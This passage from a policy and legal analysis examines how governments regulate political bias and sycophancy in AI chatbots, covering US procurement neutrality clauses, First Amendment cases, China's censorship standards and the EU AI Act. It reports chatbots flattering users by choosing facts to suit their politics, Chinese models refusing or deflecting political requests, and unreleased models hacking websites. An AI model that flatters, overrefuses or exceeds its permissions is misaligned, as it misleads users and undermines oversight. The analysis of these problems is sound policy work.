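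Purchasing also has practical advantages over legislation. The few companies that make the leading models all want the government's business, so an agency can get answers that a journalist or an ordinary customer can't. The budget office's list covers several things that outsiders most want to know, including system prompts, filters and concessions to foreign governments. But citizens may not benefit directly, because GSA promised in its March draft to keep vendors' confidential documents secret. A contracting officer might learn why a chatbot plays down the cost of tariffs while its users do not.

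The main objection is that the officials who decide what counts as neutral have political interests of their own. An administration that has staked its reputation on tariffs is badly placed to judge whether a chatbot's account of their effects is ideological. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter final clause offers fewer opportunities for political abuse but could still let an official "force the hand of a vendor".

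An official could have this effect without ending a contract. If a vendor does not know which questions the government will ask or how it will grade the answers, and the government can suspend the model at any time, the easiest precaution is to avoid anything the current administration might object to. If an election changed the party in power, the company would have a reason to lean the other way. A Democratic administration could keep the final clause word for word and treat doubts about climate policy as the unsolicited ideology. People who welcome the power now therefore have reason to consider how their opponents would use it.

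The danger is greater when a few large government contracts matter to a company than when most of its revenue comes from subscribers who would notice a change. OpenAI, for example, could lose far more by annoying its users than by losing one agency's business. But the government has other ways to hurt a company, as Anthropic found in a dispute over military uses of its models.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

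The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from telling private speakers what to say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and held that Texas could not override them just to correct what it saw as a political imbalance. If a chatbot's answers are the developer's speech in the same way, a law requiring every consumer chatbot to be neutral would probably fail.

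US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a company's claim to free-speech protection might be weaker if it handed its decisions to an AI tool, because they would be less closely tied to a person's judgement. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information.

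Legal scholars also disagree about whether the Constitution protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally should, partly for the sake of the people who read the output. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no person decides to communicate what a model produces, so it is nobody's speech. His argument is persuasive for a stray sentence about a recipe but less so for political answers, because developers such as OpenAI write pages of instructions about how to discuss taxes or abortion and train the model to follow them. A company that deliberately shapes its chatbot's political answers has a stronger claim that they are its speech than one that leaves them to the training data.

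Someone who asks a chatbot about tariffs has an interest in getting an answer that the government has not edited, whether or not the chatbot or its maker counts as a speaker.

A purchasing rule is easier to defend than a law that binds every AI company, because a company can decline the contract. But the government can't use its money to control what a supplier says outside the contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed their speech outside the programme. By that reasoning, an agency can ask for a neutral chatbot for its own staff, but would have a weak legal case if it refused to buy from a company because the public version of its chatbot criticised the president.

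The most relevant recent ruling concerns a company's own speech. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it as a risk to the supply chain. Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. In September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected that claim by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the main passage of the ruling. The judges accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. They noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a part in a $200 million contract in July 2025, when the company's views were already well known.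 The third judge did not rule on the free speech question, because she thought no statute authorised the exclusion.

The court did not consider whether Claude's answers are speech, or whether a neutrality clause is constitutional. But its ruling suggests that a vendor could struggle to prove an agency punished it for its politics if the agency can point to a contract term the vendor refused. The decision may not stand. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

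### What China requires

China regulates the services that the US order does not cover. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt systems that organisations develop but do not offer to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their services from producing content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability (summarised in Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*).

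Companies must show that they comply before they launch. Under a technical standard from February 2024, they must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering the standard's list of risks. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model that avoided politics completely would fail. Providers then register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The think tank CEIAS reports that 611 services and 306 apps had done so by November 2025.

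Chinese models still avoid many political questions despite the limit on refusals. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 political questions. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30 to 60% of the time and the Western models 0 to 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so it is unlikely that the Chinese models were just less capable.

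A high refusal rate could still come from general caution. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same requests for help with political activities and changed only the setting, for example from China to a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused more when a request would help people act together than when it only expressed an opinion, even if the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research had found the same priority in Chinese censorship of social media, which often tolerates criticism but suppresses calls to gather.

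The models were cruder than the human censors in some respects, as they also refused some criticism that did not call for action. In Chinese, they tended to change the subject instead of openly declining. Liu and colleagues suggest that a provider who faces penalties for permitting too much, but few for blocking too much, will err towards blocking. They caution that Chinese developers also differ from American ones in their data and methods, so the experiments do not prove that the regulations caused the pattern.

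Models from other countries avoid some subjects too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. The study sometimes counted a model as refusing when it said that it did not know the person, so some of these refusals may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than avoidance.

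China's rules can affect people elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found the difference between settings even in open-weight models, so the restrictions may remain in copies that people run abroad. State media can also enter the training data of American models. Fortune (2026) describes research on this, but notes that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated any American company's model. If an agency asked a vendor about changes made for foreign governments, as the budget office suggests, the answer would not reveal this influence, because the vendor made no such change.

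Both countries' rules use vague political terms and leave companies to turn them into training instructions, which encourages caution. But an American company that ignores the order loses the federal government as a customer, while a Chinese company that ignores the rules can't legally offer its service to the public. The US order lets users ask for partisan material, whereas China's rules limit what users can get however they ask. American companies and campaigners also persuaded GSA to remove its strictest wording, and Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court.

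The US order and China's rules differ most in their aims. The US order is meant to secure neutrality, though officials may define it in their own interest, while China's rules are meant to secure support for official values. Strict enforcement of those values might well reduce polarisation. If every chatbot gave every user the government's position, opinions would tend to converge on it, but people couldn't learn from their chatbot when the government was wrong.

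### Would disclosure work better?

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that GSA's changes showed how "unworkable" the neutrality requirement was, both technically and contractually. Many critics conclude that governments should make companies disclose their design choices instead.

An agency could enforce a measurable form of neutrality by adopting a paired test like Anthropic's and requiring equally good help on at least 95% of pairs. A vendor could then check its model before bidding. The difficulty is choosing the pairs, since somebody has to decide whether to include, for example, the fairness of the 2020 election. If the government publishes the questions, outsiders can object to that choice, but a vendor could also train its model to pass. GSA's undisclosed benchmarks are harder to cheat, but keeping them secret also makes them harder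 for outsiders to challenge. An agency could avoid much of the problem by publishing the topics and marking rules and keeping only the exact wording of the questions secret.

A disclosure rule requires less political judgement from officials than a neutrality rule. It could require vendors to publish their system prompts, their instructions to raters on political subjects, and the results of their bias tests, without specifying what any of these should contain. For example, a vendor that told its chatbot to put the benefits of tariffs first would have to publish that instruction. Users could then decide whether they liked the vendor's choices, and researchers could test whether the model followed them.

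Disclosure would miss slant that no one intended, including most of what a model learns from its data, and it relies on companies to describe themselves honestly. Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticises the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own models and subjecting existing contracts to only weak scrutiny. Disclosure only to officials could also make political pressure easier, because an official who has read a company's instructions on abortion would know which sentence to complain about. Publishing the documents would reduce that risk, because outsiders could see when a sentence was removed.

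Compulsory disclosure can also violate the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It held that the state was probably forcing the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A rule that made every AI company explain its position on "ideological bias" could fail for the same reason. A rule that made companies publish their existing system prompts may be easier to defend, because it would require them to disclose a fact. Setting disclosure terms in government contracts is again safer, since a company that objects can decline to bid. The executive order already lets companies comply through disclosure, so an agency could require publication in its next contract without waiting for Congress.

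## Can the law target manipulation and flattery instead of opinions?

A law can regulate how a chatbot treats its users without deciding which opinions are neutral. A ban on flattery, for example, would apply equally to a chatbot that flattered conservatives and one that flattered liberals. The EU, several US states and China have rules of this general kind, but legislators wrote them mostly to address other problems, such as suicide, addiction and fraud.

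Suppose a voter tells a chatbot that he opposes his country's carbon tax and asks whether it has worked. The chatbot gives him accurate figures on fuel bills and mentions two haulage firms that closed, but leaves out the fall in emissions and the rebate most households receive. He then votes against the tax, as he had always intended. The rules differ widely in how they treat this case.

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover this answer? |
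|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act: duties for the most powerful models | August 2025 | Only if it forms part of manipulation on a large scale |
| EU political advertising regulation | October 2025 | No, unless a party or advertiser is behind it |
| EU Digital Services Act: duties for very large services | January 2027 for ChatGPT | Probably, at least when ChatGPT searches the web |
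| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | No; it mainly protects children and people in crisis |
| US consumer protection law | Long established | Only if the company misled him about its product |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | No, if the chatbot only answers questions |

### What the EU's ban on manipulation requires

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into three main parts, and a regulator would have to prove all of them.

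The ban's first condition is that the system uses subliminal techniques, which work below the level of awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (the Act's wording, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude accidents. This matters because sycophancy is usually unintended. A regulator could argue that choosing facts according to the user's opinion without telling them is deceptive. The company would reply that every sentence was true and that newspapers do the same.

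The technique must also distort the person's behaviour, by impairing his ability to make an informed decision so much that he decides something he otherwise would not have. The case fails here, because the voter did what he had always planned to do. The ban covers changed decisions, but flattery mostly reinforces decisions people have already made. A regulator would have a stronger case if the voter had hoped the tax was failing but suspected it was working. Egorov and Sonin consider this kind of user the most vulnerable. Even then, the regulator would have to show that the chatbot changed his vote, and because the ballot is secret, the only evidence of how he voted would be his word.

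Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble gives damage to health and financial interests as examples. Voting for a different party is not obviously a harm, and a court that called it one would be judging how the man should have voted. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines include AI companions designed to make users more engaged among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, provided that they do not manipulate or deceive.

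The ban is better suited to an owner who steers users on purpose. If a company gave its chatbot secret instructions like those in Velez and colleagues' experiment, the deception would be clear. The regulator could also rely on the company's objective, since the Act covers techniques meant to distort behaviour as well as those that do distort it. The regulator would still have to prove that harm was likely.

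National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. No authority appears to have fined a chatbot company for political manipulation.

The Act separately classes AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. A campaign's persuasive chatbot would probably qualify, but a general-purpose adviser would not, because its maker does not intend it for that use. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2027. The postponement does not affect the ban.

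### Duties to look for political risks

The EU also makes companies look for risks before anyone has proved harm. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. It names four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

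The code's definition of manipulation is broader than the ban in one respect, because it covers distorted beliefs as well as distorted behaviour. But it concerns the strategic use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or important decision-makers. A developer would therefore have to test whether its model could run a persuasion campaign like the ones Hackenburg and colleagues simulated. The developer could reasonably treat a model's habit of telling each voter what they want to hear as a separate problem, because it is not strategic.

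The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes manipulation, and Meta refused to sign. The code added to OpenAI's formal commitments, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its own safety framework in April 2025, three months before the code appeared. The Commission has had little time to enforce these duties, because it gained the power to do so only in August 2026.

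The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is more promising for everyday political advice. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to elections (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The maximum fine is 6% of global revenue (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026).

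These duties don't require proof that any voter changed his mind. The Commission could ask OpenAI whether it had considered that ChatGPT might give supporters and opponents of a carbon tax different facts, and what it had done about it. But OpenAI would write the first assessment, and could cite the tiny effect of memory in the Princeton audit as evidence that the risk is low.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that ChatGPT often answers without searching. They suggest that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Until the Commission or a court settles this, the answer about the carbon tax could be covered if ChatGPT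 looked up the fuel prices, but not if it relied on its training.

Other advisers come under the Act because they are part of services it covers. The EU is already investigating Grok because it is part of X, which the EU had designated earlier. But that investigation began over sexualised images. The August decision did not cover Claude or Google's separate Gemini app.

The EU's political advertising regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor, and lets advertisers target people online only with personal data that those people provided and explicitly agreed could be used for political advertising. It covers paid messages and those that parties produce themselves, so a party's own chatbot would probably be covered. An ordinary ChatGPT answer would not, because no party or advertiser is behind it. Because of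 the regulation, Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU. An AI company that faced costly duties for political answers might likewise stop giving them.

### Companion laws and consumer protection in the United States

American legislators have concentrated on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it might cover ChatGPT. But operators' main duties are to make clear that the chatbot is not human, have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, remind children to take breaks, and keep sexual material away from them. An early draft also restricted features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, which might have limited flattery, but legislators removed that restriction. A company could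 therefore comply with SB 243 even if its chatbot gave the voter only the case against the tax.

New York has a similar law. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares American and Chinese policy, concludes that these US laws let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm.

State attorneys general have gone further by using general consumer protection law. A group of them (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies on 9 December 2025, calling sycophantic outputs a "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's autonomy. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* puts their number at 42. The attorneys general blamed post-training that gives too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, the same fault OpenAI had described in its flattering GPT-4o update. Their 16 demands included safety tests before release,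 independent audits, published statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and keeping decisions about revenue separate from decisions about safety. None of this was limited to children. But the harms they listed were all things like death, violence, poisoning and psychosis, and a letter has no legal force of its own.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. According to ArcaMax, the complaint describes sycophancy as a tendency to affirm users' beliefs instead of challenging them, and alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT this way because longer conversations produce more data and more subscriptions. That description fits the voter's chatbot. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also lists lost "critical thinking skills" among the harms, though most concern violence, suicide and addiction. Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Eight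 States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users.

If these cases reach trial, the states may have trouble proving the commercial motive. They could cite Cheng and colleagues' evidence that flattery brings users back, but OpenAI could cite Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence that more flattery does not.

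The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no public sign that it is examining their models' political answers. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 14 October the agency demanded documents from both companies about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that it is looking for consumer protection violations. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The incidents behind the investigation include unreleased models hacking websites.

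The law could target manipulation and flattery if they broke a company's promise. Under federal law, a business deceives customers if it misleads reasonable people about something that affects their choices. OpenAI tells the public that ChatGPT is objective by default. If OpenAI's own tests showed that the model picked facts to suit each user's politics, and the company kept advertising objectivity, the FTC could argue that customers were not getting what they were promised. The agency would not have to prove that anyone's vote had changed. However, a company can protect itself by promising less. The FTC can also prohibit "unfair" practices that no promise covers, but it must then show a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid. That would be hard to show here, because users could have asked the chatbot for the other side.

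Two days after the attorneys general sent their letter, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful outputs. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. But the part about truthful outputs could affect laws against flattery. If a state required chatbots to mention the fall in emissions as well as the fuel bills, a company could argue that the state was making it alter a truthful answer. The order also called for a federal law to replace state rules, except those on child safety. State laws that protect children are therefore less likely to be overridden than laws meant to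 improve political advice for adults.

### China's rule against excessive pandering

China has the most direct legal ban on flattery. Its interim measures on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. According to 郭's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), they forbid providers to pander excessively to users, or to induce emotional dependence or addiction, in ways that damage users' real relationships. They also forbid using emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds that services must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and show a pop-up when they detect signs of dependence.

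Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that these rules exclude customer service and other tools that don't provide continuing emotional interaction. They would not protect someone who asked a Chinese chatbot a single question about carbon prices, but they might protect someone who complained to an AI companion every evening about his neighbours' politics, if the companion kept agreeing with him until he stopped speaking to them. The harm would be the lost friendship, which is easier to observe than a distorted belief.

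The measures are not politically neutral, because the same list also forbids content that threatens state power or national unity. Their treatment of flattery could still be a model for other countries, but the wording is vague. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, support the measures but criticise their unclear definitions and crude criteria for deciding who is vulnerable. They want a general definition backed by a list of examples, and a risk assessment before a service launches. A company that can't tell how much agreement is "excessive" may make its chatbot cold to avoid breaking the rules.

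### Where does courtesy end?

A good law against flattery would have to allow politeness. A chatbot that tells the voter it understands why his fuel bill annoys him has done nothing wrong. The attorneys general define sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Taken literally, this definition would cover almost no real chatbot, because developers also reward accuracy and safety. A broader definition based on "overly agreeable" answers would include ordinary kindness.

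In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts did more than validation to make people's views more extreme. This suggests a better dividing line for a law about political advice, which could depend only on whether a user's stated opinion changes which facts he gets, and not on tone. Such a law would miss flattery that only increases affective polarisation, but a court could count the differences in the facts users were given.

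For example, an auditor could list ten important facts in favour of the carbon tax and ten against, then ask the same question 400 times as a supporter and 400 times as an opponent. If a fact appears in about half the answers, its frequency could differ between the two groups by up to about 7 percentage points by chance. A difference of 23 points, as in the opening replies that Conlon and Schwardmann analysed, would be too large to attribute to chance. A regulator could set the limit at an average of 10 points across all 20 facts.

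The number would be precise but would depend on several debatable choices. Somebody has to pick the 20 facts, and the tax's opponents may say that half of the supporters' list is speculation. Some differences between answers are also justified, because a user who misunderstands the rebate needs a longer explanation of it than one who understands it. A developer could also pass the test by putting all 20 facts into every answer, which few people would read, or by refusing to discuss the tax. The regulator would need to measure refusals and usefulness as well.

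Even a perfect measurement would not prove harm. Most laws require a victim with an identifiable loss, but slanted political advice may affect several million people only slightly, and none of them could win a lawsuit over it. This is the strongest reason to regulate how companies design and test AI advisers instead of waiting for somebody to sue over an answer.

### Audits, access and design standards

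The Digital Services Act requires independent audits at least once a year. That is often enough to catch a lasting problem, but it could miss one like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which was available for only a few days. Auditors would also learn little about a model that OpenAI replaced before they finished. Regulators could instead require a short standard test whenever a company makes a major change to a model or its system prompt, and use the yearly audit to check whether the company ran those tests honestly. The auditors would have to test the consumer app, not just the API.

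Some outside assessors already work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. There is no public sign that any of them examines how the models discuss politics. METR mainly studies what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour. Transluce and Goodfire develop ways of examining models that could in principle help to find political slant. The arrangements are voluntary, so the companies agree what the assessors may look at. The companies can also withhold some confidential details from publication, whereas the attorneys general wanted outside evaluators to be free to publish without the company's approval.

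A government could extend this work to politics by requiring companies to give assessors access for that purpose. The EU's code already expects signatories to use independent evaluators for systemic risks in most cases, so the Commission could ask that evaluations of manipulation cover political sycophancy.

Giving academic researchers access would spread the work more widely. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that, once the duties apply to ChatGPT, researchers who pass an official vetting process will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers will have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is less useful for ChatGPT because conversations are private. Vetted researchers could ask OpenAI to repeat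 the Princeton audit across thousands of accounts instead of 160 and to share only scores for the answers' slant, so that nobody outside the company reads the conversations. Because they would depend on OpenAI to do the scoring properly, they would need to check it on a sample of conversations from volunteers.

OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable archive of the ads it shows in the EU. Outsiders could use it to check whether the company is keeping its promise to refuse political ads, but not whether advertising has made the answers more flattering.

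None of the rules in the table specifically requires a company to explain how memory changed a political answer. EU data protection law comes closest. It treats political opinions as sensitive data, which a company generally may not process without explicit consent or another specific justification, and it gives people the right to see what a company holds about them. The voter could use that right to find out that the chatbot had recorded his opposition to the tax, but he still would not know that it had left out the rebate for that reason. The attorneys general went further and asked companies to notify users who had received harmful sycophantic answers, but a company would have to detect those answers first. They also asked for a permanent on-screen warning, but a legal right to see how the chatbot would answer without memory would help the voter more.

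Design standards would try to prevent the problem. *Designed to Agree* describes a catalogue of 37 dark patterns in chatbots that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, published in May 2026. One of them, "selective framing", explicitly includes reinforcing users' beliefs. The University of Southern California's Neely Center has drawn up a code describing what a socially beneficial chatbot would do. A standard for political advice could simply require that a user's politics never change which main facts appear in an answer, and the test above could be used to check this.

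In the EU, regulators could treat compliance with such a standard as evidence that a company had reduced its risks. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that complying with the Digital Services Act can help a company show that it has not broken the AI Act's ban. In the United States, a compulsory standard for political answers would face the same free speech objections as a neutrality law. A voluntary standard would not, and if a company advertised that it followed one, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat a serious, undisclosed failure to do so as deception.
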